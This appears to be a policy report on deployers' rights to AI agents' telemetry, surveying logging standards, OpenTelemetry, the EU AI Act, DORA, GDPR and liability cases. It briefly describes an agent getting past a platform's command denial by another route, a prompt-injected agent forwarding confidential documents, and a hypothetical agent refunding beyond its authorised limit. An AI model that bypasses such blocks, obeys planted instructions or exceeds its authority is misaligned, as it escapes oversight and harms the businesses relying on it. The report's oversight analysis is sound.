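# Should deployers of AI agents have a right to independent telemetry on them?

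## What an agent's telemetry contains and who records it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. In most current agents, a language model chooses each step and other programs carry it out. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and move money, and many buy the agent from another company instead of building one. The seller then often holds the detailed record of what the agent did, and the buyer sees only what the seller chooses to show. Some people want a statute giving the buyer a right to the rest of the record. Others would leave access to contracts and open technical standards, and still others would keep disclosure narrow because the records can contain trade secrets, personal data and details useful to an attacker.

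The vendor is the company that supplies the agent and often runs it on its own servers. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses "provider" for roughly the same role. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, such as a bank or a shop. A third-party monitor is a person or firm, independent of the vendor, that a deployer or a regulator appoints to watch the agent. This report uses "deployer" in the Act's sense, but research papers do not always do so. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the word for the company that operates the system and serves it to users, which in the cases discussed here is usually the vendor.

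Telemetry means the records that a running system sends out about its activity. What those records can hold depends on how an agent works. A language model only produces text from text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's message and any relevant documents, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run another program, such as a database query or a payment. The harness runs that program, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. Documents and data that the harness fetches and adds to the prompt are called retrieved context. A harness can also hand part of the job to a second agent, and Chan and colleagues point out that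 each such sub-agent is one more thing that can malfunction or be attacked.

The harness usually writes the log as well, since every prompt, tool call and result passes through it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a log format for agent sessions, expects a modern harness to record a run in full: the prompts, the model's reasoning text, its replies, and each tool call with its arguments and results. The format records each tool call as two events, one before the program runs and one after, paired by a shared identifier. It requires the name and version of the harness, but the agent's identity is optional. So keeping a detailed record is technically routine, and whoever controls the harness decides how much of it to keep and who can read it.

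### A refund of €840

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer buys a customer-service agent from a vendor. The retailer's policy lets the agent refund up to €200 when a customer keeps a damaged item and requires a manager's approval for anything above that. A customer writes that her sofa arrived with a torn seam and that she will keep it but would like some money back. Eleven seconds later, the agent has refunded her €840, the full price of the sofa.

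| Time | Span | Model | Prompt | Retrieved document | Tool and arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Model call, service agent | Model A | Vendor's instructions; customer's complaint | – | – | Requests a policy search and an order lookup | – |
| 14:02:09 | Retrieval | – | – | Refund policy, section 4: limit of €200 if the customer keeps the item | Policy search: "damaged item refund" | One document | – |
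| 14:02:10 | Tool call | – | – | – | Order lookup: order 5117 | Sofa, €840, delivered | – |
| 14:02:12 | Model call, service agent | Model A | Everything above | – | – | Requests a hand-off to the payments agent | – |
| 14:02:14 | Hand-off | – | – | – | Payments agent: "Refund order 5117, damaged on arrival, order total €840" | Accepted | – |
| 14:02:15 | Model call, payments agent | Model B | Payment instructions; hand-off message | – | – | Requests a refund of €840 | – |
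| 14:02:18 | Tool call | – | – | – | Issue refund: order 5117, €840 | Paid | None recorded |

Each row is a span, the record of one timed step. The linked spans of one run make up a trace. (A last model call, which the table leaves out, produced a polite reply to the customer.)

With the whole trace, the retailer can find the fault fairly quickly. The search returned the right policy, and the service agent had the €200 limit in its prompt at 14:02:12, but the hand-off message left the limit out. The payments agent never received the policy, only an order total and an instruction to refund. The retailer might ask the vendor to include the policy in every hand-off, or put a hard limit of €200 in the payment program itself.

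Without the trace, the retailer knows only that €840 left its account and that a customer received an email. Those facts have several other possible explanations. The search might have returned last year's policy, the complaint might have contained text written to manipulate the agent, or a manager might have approved the payment. Each problem would need a different fix, and different parties may have to bear the loss.

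Ordinary monitoring would not have raised an alarm, because nothing crashed and every program did what the agent requested. Microsoft, which sells monitoring tools for agents, gave a similar example in a 2026 security post. A research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. The usual health measures (uptime, response time, error rate) stay normal throughout. Microsoft advises logging the prompts and responses, where the retrieved content came from, which tools ran and with what arguments, and what permissions were in effect.

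The hand-off is the row most likely to be missing from a real log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts recording messages and hand-offs between agents as a separate capability, which a log of only model calls and tool calls lacks. Even if both agents keep good logs, someone has to connect them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The system does not yet pass a common trace identifier from agent to agent, which would let someone follow the request directly. One team built all five agents. If different companies supplied the retailer's payments and service agents, the retailer would need records from both companies and a way to match them.

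The table also has no column for reasoning. Model A may well have generated intermediate text before the hand-off at 14:02:12 that bears on why the limit dropped out. Vendors often withhold or summarise this reasoning, and their grounds for doing so are part of the argument over limited disclosure.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) shows how software can produce a log of this kind. The software replaces each public function of the agent with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original function, and then writes either a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result or an "error" event. Every event carries a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier. The software sorts the records into operational (which functions ran, and for how long), cognitive (prompts, outputs and any reasoning text the model returns)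 and contextual (traffic with databases, files and outside services). Two design choices would matter to the retailer. The operational record holds summaries of arguments and results, so it could omit an amount. And a logging failure never blocks the agent, which is sensible for a tool that must not bring down a live service, but it means that a payment can go through without being logged.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

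A log is of little use to an outsider if every vendor names its fields differently. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to produce and send telemetry. OpenTelemetry (2026) lists the project's parts as programming interfaces and development kits, a protocol, semantic conventions, instrumentation, and tools such as the Collector. Instrumentation is code that records what happens inside an application as telemetry, and the protocol sends that telemetry to wherever someone wants to read it. The semantic conventions are a shared vocabulary, so programmers working separately on different libraries can describe a web request in the same terms.

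The project has been extending this vocabulary to language models and agents. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a typical trace, in which an outer span covers the agent's whole run and contains one span for each model call and one for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and, for agents, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list the fields in detail. They cover the model requested and the model that responded, the number of tokens (the units in which models process text) in the input and output, the agent's name and version, an identifier for the conversation, the name of each tool, and any error.

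In OpenTelemetry, the fields for a run's content are "opt-in" and stay empty unless someone switches them on. They cover the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, the arguments and results of tool calls, the search queries and the retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry says that instrumentation should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span.

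On the default settings, the refund trace would show little more than that model A ran, a search ran, an order lookup ran, model A ran again, a second agent started, model B ran, and a tool with a name like "issue refund" finished without error at 14:02:18. It would omit the €200 limit, the wording of the hand-off and the figure of €840. A law or contract that promised a deployer only "OpenTelemetry-compatible telemetry" could leave the retailer with almost nothing it needed.

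Turning on content recording helps a great deal, but gaps remain. The field for retrieved documents only has to hold an identifier and a relevance score for each one, so the retailer might learn that the agent fetched document 123 and still have to work out what it contained that day. The agent's instrumentation may also allow messages to be filtered or shortened before they reach the log. The published list of fields for a tool call has none for approval, so "None recorded" in the last row of the table could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the log had nowhere to put the manager's name. A vendor can add its own approval field, but then vendors no longer share a common vocabulary.

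The conventions are also unfinished and carry the status "Development". OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August. Field names from the older pages may have changed since. Companies still use the conventions, and several widely used coding agents already export telemetry through OpenTelemetry. Wang also cautions that spans are not produced automatically. Somebody has to write instrumentation for each agent framework, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for every new one. The project has been testing whether a team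 of AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### Three hosting arrangements

The same refund could leave very different records depending on where the harness runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the company that runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while the company that provides a tool sees only the requests that reach that tool.

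| Arrangement | Who writes the full log | Who can read every field | What the deployer's own systems record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer runs the harness | Deployer | Deployer, apart from reasoning that the model's supplier withholds | Everything that passes through the harness |
| Vendor hosts the agent | Vendor | Vendor, with the same exception if it buys in the model | Requests to the deployer's own order and payment systems |
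| Agent is part of a larger software product | The product's maker, with separate logs at any other supplier | Possibly no single company | Very little, if orders and payments also live in the product |

If the retailer runs the harness on its own machines and buys only the use of a model, it can switch on every opt-in field, wrap the agent's functions as AgentTrace does, and keep the results for as long as it likes. If the harness is the vendor's closed software but still runs on the retailer's machines, the retailer can use a partial substitute. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that collects traces and measurements from running Linux programs without changing their source code. It starts with request rates, errors, delays and which services call which. From these, the retailer could learn that the agent contacted the payment service at 14:02:18, but not what the hand-off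 said. AlSayyad and colleagues similarly complain that system-level tracing in general offers little to link what the agent inferred with what the machine executed.

The dispute over rights mostly concerns agents that the vendor hosts. The vendor's harness logs these agents' activity on the vendor's servers, and the retailer gets a dashboard, an export or nothing, depending on the product and the contract. The retailer does keep the records of its own systems, but how much they contain depends on where the agent's tools run. OpenTelemetry distinguishes tools that run on the agent's side from "functions", for which the agent only generates the parameters and the client's software carries out the action. If the refund tool is a function, the retailer's software receives "order 5117, €840" before any money moves, and can log the request or refuse it. If the vendor's servers send the refund instruction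 directly to the payment company, the retailer learns of the refund afterward, from its bank statement.

The vendor may also have no full log to share. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an agent may choose not to store inputs, to protect users' privacy, and that business customers have asked for this. In 2024 some cloud companies were already selling model access with "no logging", which in one case meant deletion after 72 hours. A retailer that had bought such a service and took a month to learn about the €840 would have a right of access but no records to see, so a workable right has to cover how long records must be kept.

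In the third arrangement, the agent is a feature of another product, such as a customer-service platform or an accounting package. The product's maker may have bought the model, or the whole agent, from another company, in which case the records are split between them. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from agents that run inside the software-hosting platform GitHub, gives examples of a platform's own logs. These can contain the agent's visible messages, its tool calls, the responses, and the location and size of the file that held the prompt. The examples printed in the paper omit the text of the prompt, but one records that the platform denied the agent a command and named the rule, and that the agent then published its summary by another route. That permission decision is close to the approval field that OpenTelemetry's list lacks. What a deployer gets depends on what each platform's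 engineers chose to record. The deployer's fallback is also weakest here, because a retailer that keeps its orders, refund policy and payments inside the same product has hardly any system of its own that the agent would have touched.

### Four meanings of the right

People often mean different things by a right to telemetry. The least demanding version is a right to see the records, for instance on a page of the vendor's website. This would let the retailer look up order 5117 and read the seven rows, provided the vendor had captured the content and kept it. It would not help much in finding out whether the same thing had happened to four hundred other customers.

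For that, the retailer needs to export the records in a format its own software can process, and compare them with its payment ledger. It could then search for every refund above €200 with no approval, and keep the results after the vendor has deleted its copy. Common field names matter most here. Wang observes that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, so a right to export is more useful when the format is agreed.

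A retailer with no engineers to spare may want a specialist to monitor its agent, which requires a right to let a third party receive the records. An ordinary right of access does not imply this. A vendor might willingly show the retailer a trace but object to sharing it with a monitoring firm that also works for the vendor's competitors. The customer who complained about her sofa also has an interest, since the trace contains her message and her order. Access can be partial, and Chan and colleagues suggest varying both the detail (aggregate figures, records without names, or identifiable ones) and the quantity (every record, those that match an approved search, or single records on request with a reason).

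Seeing, exporting and passing on telemetry all involve the record that the vendor's harness wrote. If the vendor's software dropped a span, or somebody edited one, the retailer and its monitor would receive the faulty version. A right to *independent* telemetry, taken strictly, is a right to a record that the vendor did not write and does not control. The retailer's payment log is one such record. Another would come from a gateway, a program run by the retailer that all the agent's tool calls must pass through. With a vendor-hosted agent, the retailer could set up a gateway only if the vendor agreed to route the traffic through it, and a monitor could record what happens inside the harness only if the vendor gave it access to its servers. A law that granted this would affect how vendors build and run their systems, which is a greater demand than handing over a file. The independent record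 would also be narrower in most cases. A gateway in front of the payment system would capture the order number, the amount and the time of the refund, but only the vendor's log would contain the policy text and the hand-off message.

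## What the law now gives deployers

No law in the EU, the United States or Singapore expressly gives deployers in general a right to their agents' traces. Several laws give particular deployers something narrower, usually for another purpose, such as keeping banks running or protecting personal data. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the refund problem, because it requires vendors to build logging into some systems and deployers to monitor those systems. The Act leaves open whether a deployer can demand a log held on the vendor's servers.

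### The AI Act's logging duties

Suppose a logistics company buys an agent to screen applicants for forklift driving jobs, and the vendor hosts it. The agent reads each application, checks the applicant's licence against a register, scores the application out of 100 and sends the recruiter a ranked shortlist. An experienced driver with a foreign licence scores 31 and is rejected. She complains, and the company wants to know whether the agent failed to recognise her licence. The recruiter's screen shows the score and a two-sentence summary. The register lookup and its result are in the vendor's log.

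This agent belongs to the Act's "high-risk" class, which carries its heaviest duties short of a ban. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that put a system in the class, and one of them is filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The wording of the two main logging articles appears in the European Commission's *Article 12* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, pages of its online guide to the Act. They work together with several others:

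| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can record events automatically, including events relevant to the deployer's monitoring |
| Article 13(3)(f) | Vendor | Describe in the instructions for use, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs |
| Article 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs that are under its control, for at least six months |
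| Article 25(4) | Vendor and its own suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs in order to comply |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may present a risk |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for at least six months |

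Article 12 states the log's purpose but specifies very little of what it must contain. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a screening agent, the vendor decides which events are relevant, and it might choose to log when each application arrives and when the agent issues each score. The article does not mention prompts, tool calls or retrieved documents, so a vendor could argue that a log without the licence lookup complies.

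Article 13(3)(f) requires the vendor's instructions to explain any mechanism the screening agent has for collecting logs, such as an export function. If the agent has no such mechanism, the vendor can reply that there is nothing relevant to describe.

Who runs the harness matters most under Article 26(6). If the logistics company ran it, the company would control the log and have to keep it for six months. Because the vendor runs it, the company must keep only the records that reach its own systems, and Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the rest. The Act excuses the company for not having the full log, but that doesn't help the company read it.

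Article 25(4) does mention technical access, but this is access for vendors. It would help the screening vendor get what it needs from the company that supplies its language model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made a breach of this paragraph punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The vendor's customers gain only indirectly, because a vendor that can see more of its supplier's records has more to pass on.

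### Whether the duties add up to a right of access

A lawyer for the logistics company would first argue from the purpose of the logs that the Act must imply some access to them. Article 12 makes the deployer's monitoring one of the reasons for having a log, and Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee the system must be able to follow its operation and notice anomalies. Under Article 86, the rejected driver can demand that the company, not the vendor, clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision. If the vendor records the relevant events but withholds them, the company cannot do several things the Act requires.

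The wording better supports the vendor, though. Articles 19 and 26(6) use the same phrase about control, so they divide the logs between the two companies according to who already holds them, and neither requires one company to give its logs to the other. Article 26(5) ties monitoring to the vendor's own instructions, which could describe monitoring based on scores and summaries. The legislators did write an access rule in Article 21, which requires vendors to give a competent authority access to these same logs on a reasoned request, but that article has no equivalent rule for deployers.

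On the most likely reading, the company can insist on enough information to carry out the monitoring that the instructions describe, but not on the trace. If the instructions are too thin to monitor anything, the vendor has probably breached Article 13. Even then, the Act gives the company no claim of its own against the vendor. The company can complain to the national regulator, but the regulator might not act. The European Union's amending regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. These could matter a lot, for instance if they settle whether a download button on the vendor's website puts the logs "under the control" of the deployer.

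Regulators have much stronger powers than deployers. The amending regulation puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and retain data and documents. It can also inspect the company's premises, copy its records, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help with monitoring. EU law therefore already allows a third-party monitor to have access to an agent if the Office appoints it, but a monitor hired by the logistics company would have none of these powers.

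A deployer can gain more by repurposing an agent for a high-risk use. If the company had bought a general office agent and set it to rejecting job applicants, Article 25(1) would treat the company as the provider of a new high-risk system. The original vendor would then have to cooperate with it, which since the July amendment includes providing technical documentation, information about known failure modes and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". A company that repurposes an agent can thus have a firmer claim to access than one that buys an agent made for the job. But the company would also take on all the provider's duties, including assessing the system before use. The vendor can avoid its obligation entirely by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Access for testing also falls well short of a record of what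 the agent did with a particular application.

### When the duties start, and which agents they miss

None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, according to National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

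Many older systems will escape for longer. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, calls the date on which the first unit reached the market decisive. A vendor that launches its screening agent in November 2027 could go on selling the same design to new customers without meeting the logging rules. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

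It is unclear how this will work for agents, since vendors often change their models and prompts. A recital of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the vendor did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system from before the deadline never went through such an assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Replacing the language model behind a screening agent should probably count as a significant change, but the vendor has a strong incentive to argue that it does not.

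The July amendment moved machinery out of the part of Annex I to which the logging articles apply directly, and required the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The provisions to be matched include Articles 12, 13 and 19 but not Article 26. A factory with an agent in one of its machines may therefore get a system that keeps logs, but no equivalent of Article 26's rules for deployers.

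Most business agents are outside the high-risk class. The Act classifies systems by use and has no category for agents, though the amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify systems. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as hiring, managing workers, school admissions, credit scoring, some insurance pricing, policing and border control. It does not cover the furniture retailer's refund agent, or agents that write software, pay suppliers, sort email or book travel. The Act may require the retailer's agent to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require a log. A vendor could therefore delete all records of the €840 refund the same evening without breaking the Act.

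### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion

Article 12 leaves the content of a log so open that what vendors record will depend largely on technical standards. An international standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, is in preparation. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. National standards bodies finished voting on an earlier draft on 11 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that by early June the standard had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry from the earlier stage, gave a planned date of 14 June 2027 for the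 version that Europe would adopt. That would leave vendors of screening agents less than six months before the duties start.

A second document, the draft European standard EN 18229-1, probably matters more to deployers. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and applies it to the AI Act. Its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard, so a vendor who followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding articles. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists among the draft's topics the events needed for deployer monitoring and the content of the instructions for use. Articles 12 and 13 are vaguest on these two points. If the final text named tool calls and their results as events for deployer monitoring, a vendor relying on the standard would have to be able to record the licence lookup. In June, Smith reported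 that the draft was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment, so the list could still change.

The two standards can make it more likely that a useful record exists and that a deployer can read it if the vendor hands it over, but they cannot create a right of access that the Act lacks.

### Rights that already bind some vendors

Banks currently have the strongest rights. Article 26 of the AI Act largely leaves them to financial law. A bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already sets, and it keeps the logs under the same rules. The financial law that deals most directly with outside vendors is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025.

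Article 30 of DORA lists terms that these companies must include in contracts with technology suppliers. When the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must give the customer a right to monitor the supplier's performance on an ongoing basis. That right includes "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the financial company, a third party it appoints and its supervisor. They can take copies of relevant documents on site, and no other contract term may obstruct these rights. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

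A bank whose payments depend on a hosted agent could use this clause to send in a monitoring firm of its choice, which is much of what supporters of a telemetry right want. But the clause does not mention traces or require the vendor to create them, so the bank still has to write into the contract what the agent should record. The clause binds the vendor only through that contract, although the supervisor will hold the bank responsible if it is missing. Because DORA is meant to protect financial stability, the clause covers only critical or important functions, which are those whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. The bank's agent for screening job applicants would very probably not qualify.

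The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many more businesses. When a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, Article 28(3)(h) requires their contract to oblige the vendor to provide all the information necessary to demonstrate compliance with that article, and to allow audits by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. The forklift drivers' applications are personal data, so the logistics company has this right without waiting for December 2027. The furniture retailer has it too, because its agent handled a customer's complaint and order.

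The GDPR audit covers how the vendor handles the data. The company could check whether the vendor followed its instructions, kept the applications secure, passed them only to approved subcontractors and deleted them on time. This might well require looking at tool calls, which show where the agent sent an applicant's details. The audit right does not cover the quality of the agent's judgment, so a vendor could fairly object if the company used it to find out why foreign licences score badly.

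Article 28(3)(e) may help more with that question, because it obliges the vendor to help the company answer requests from the people whose data it holds. When a decision is fully automated and has serious effects, those people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a credit score (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*), that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. If the driver makes such a request, the company has good grounds to demand the vendor's help. But the company would be relying on her right, and the vendor might provide a written explanation instead of the trace. If a recruiter genuinely reviews each rejection, the duty to explain the logic may not apply.

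The revised Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product seek evidence through the courts. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose an agent that runs a home heating system turns it off in January and the pipes burst. If the householder shows that her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to produce their logs, and perhaps to keep them.

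The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover the retailer's €840, which is a business's financial loss. It also does not help the rejected driver, because discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim. A business that has compensated an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim and then ask for the evidence.

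None of these rules fits the refund case well, and neither does the EU Data Act, whose right of access centres on connected products such as cars. The retailer could audit how the vendor handled its customer's data, but it would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or the vendor's goodwill to find out what happened between 14:02:12 and 14:02:15.

### The United States

American rules leave access to telemetry mostly to contracts, and federal agencies have better terms than most private buyers can get. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to write AI contracts that let them keep monitoring and testing a system's performance and risks after purchase. An agency could use those terms to ask for traces, though the memorandum does not make traces standard. The memorandum does not directly give private companies anything.

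US bank supervision resembles DORA but does not make the contract clause compulsory. In 2023 the Federal Reserve and the other two main federal bank regulators published joint guidance advising banks to consider negotiating rights to audit outside suppliers, monitor their performance and receive timely information. The guidance does not have the force of law. Under the Bank Service Company Act, however, the regulators can examine many of the services a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them, so, as in the EU, they have a clearer right to inspect the supplier than the bank does.

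State rules on automated decisions apply more directly to the screening agent. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the data used in the system and the results. An employer whose vendor holds that data must secure it by contract or risk breaching the rule. California's privacy regulator also requires a business that supplies decision technology to another business for significant decisions, including hiring, to give the buyer any facts it holds that the buyer needs for its own risk assessment. This is a rare right to information from a vendor, but it covers how the technology works in general. A risk assessment does not usually need the record of the agent's run on one applicant.

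New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates or scores between groups. This could show that a tool disadvantages women or an ethnic group, but not why the driver scored 31.

If a dispute reaches an American court, the deployer can usually demand relevant logs through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery can yield a great deal, but only from what the vendor has kept. Litigation is also slow and expensive, so few retailers would sue over €840.

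On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most capable models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into outside systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the reported problems.

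Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed on dates. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board-level review by then. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

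A deployer gains little from this. The auditor works for the AI company, reports its findings to that company's board, and examines the company's controls on its models. Neither the furniture retailer nor its monitor would see a report, let alone a trace. The retailer's vendor may not be covered, since many agent vendors build on models from the six signatories but have not signed the accord themselves. The accord does accept the principle that somebody outside an AI company should check its controls, and it leaves open making the commitments law later. For now, Trump calls them "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing them. Duball also reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and that deployers faced no new federal rules.

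The federal government is also working on technical standards for agents. MeriTalk's *Trump administration ties AI exports standards financing to new global strategies* reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation will lead an initiative on secure agents that can work with one another's systems. Such standards would not by themselves require vendors to share their records.

### Singapore

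Singapore has addressed agents more directly than either the AI Act or the White House accord. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, to have people approve significant actions, and to test agents before launch and monitor them afterwards. It applies to agents that an organisation buys as well as those it builds. It also recommends clearly dividing responsibility for an agent among the model developer, system vendor, tool supplier and organisation using it, including through contracts.

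If the furniture retailer had followed this advice, it would have required a manager's approval inside the payment tool and agreed with the vendor on the supply of logs before signing. But the framework is voluntary, so a vendor that refuses to provide logs breaks no rule. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, went somewhat further in November 2025, when it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk at financial institutions that would cover agents and AI from outside suppliers. As with DORA, the expectations apply to the institution, which has to get what it needs from its vendor.

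## The case for a legal right to telemetry

Supporters of a statute have to explain why the retailer should get more than its contract gives it. They argue that a deployer answers for what its agent does, but can't supervise the agent or explain a mistake without seeing what happened. They add that the vendor holds the records and has reasons to keep them to itself, and that most deployers are too small to get them by bargaining. Court rulings and regulators' guidance support the claim about responsibility, but the evidence on bargaining is much thinner. The argument also assumes that a business that bears responsibility should get records, not just money when something goes wrong.

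### Who answers for the agent

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the reply said that the discount could not be claimed after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v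 Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the principle behind the result as well established and cites an earlier American case that held an insurer bound by an act of its computer.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Mondaq's commentary *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* suggests that this made it easy to find the airline negligent. The case illustrates the position of a deployer that offers no explanation, but it doesn't show that a deployer lost because it lacked a vendor's log, since Air Canada may have had the records and not bothered to produce them. On the separate question of the size of the discount, the tribunal drew an adverse inference, assuming that Air Canada had produced no evidence because the evidence would not have helped it. A retailer whose vendor refuses to release a log could face the same inference, unless the tribunal accepts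 the refusal as an excuse.

A German ruling of May 2026 went further. A clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles that neither doctor held. The law firm MME (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and attributed its answers to the clinic. According to CMS, another law firm, the clinic would have been responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the ruling and Moffatt as signs that judges will apply ordinary standards to chatbots. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may reject its reasoning.

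Telemetry would have had different uses in the two cases. Air Canada's liability depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, and a deployer in its position could use records to show that it had tested and monitored its chatbot. Logs would not have given the clinic a defence, but it would have needed them to find out why the chatbot invented the titles, and perhaps to recover its costs from a supplier.

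In June 2026, another German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the statements for themselves, according to Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*. Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* cautions that this was a first-instance decision, but says the reasoning could apply to the many companies that build AI into their own products. Google ran the system itself and presumably had its records, but these other companies often would not have records of the AI they use.

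Regulators take a similar view of agents. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an agent's actions as they would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In the United States, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

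But these rulings mostly concern false statements, and the law is less settled for agents that act. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open". One likely answer is apparent authority, the rule that a business must honour what its representative does if it led the customer to reasonably rely on that representative. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the rule to customer-service chatbots, including one that issued an 80% discount nobody had authorised.

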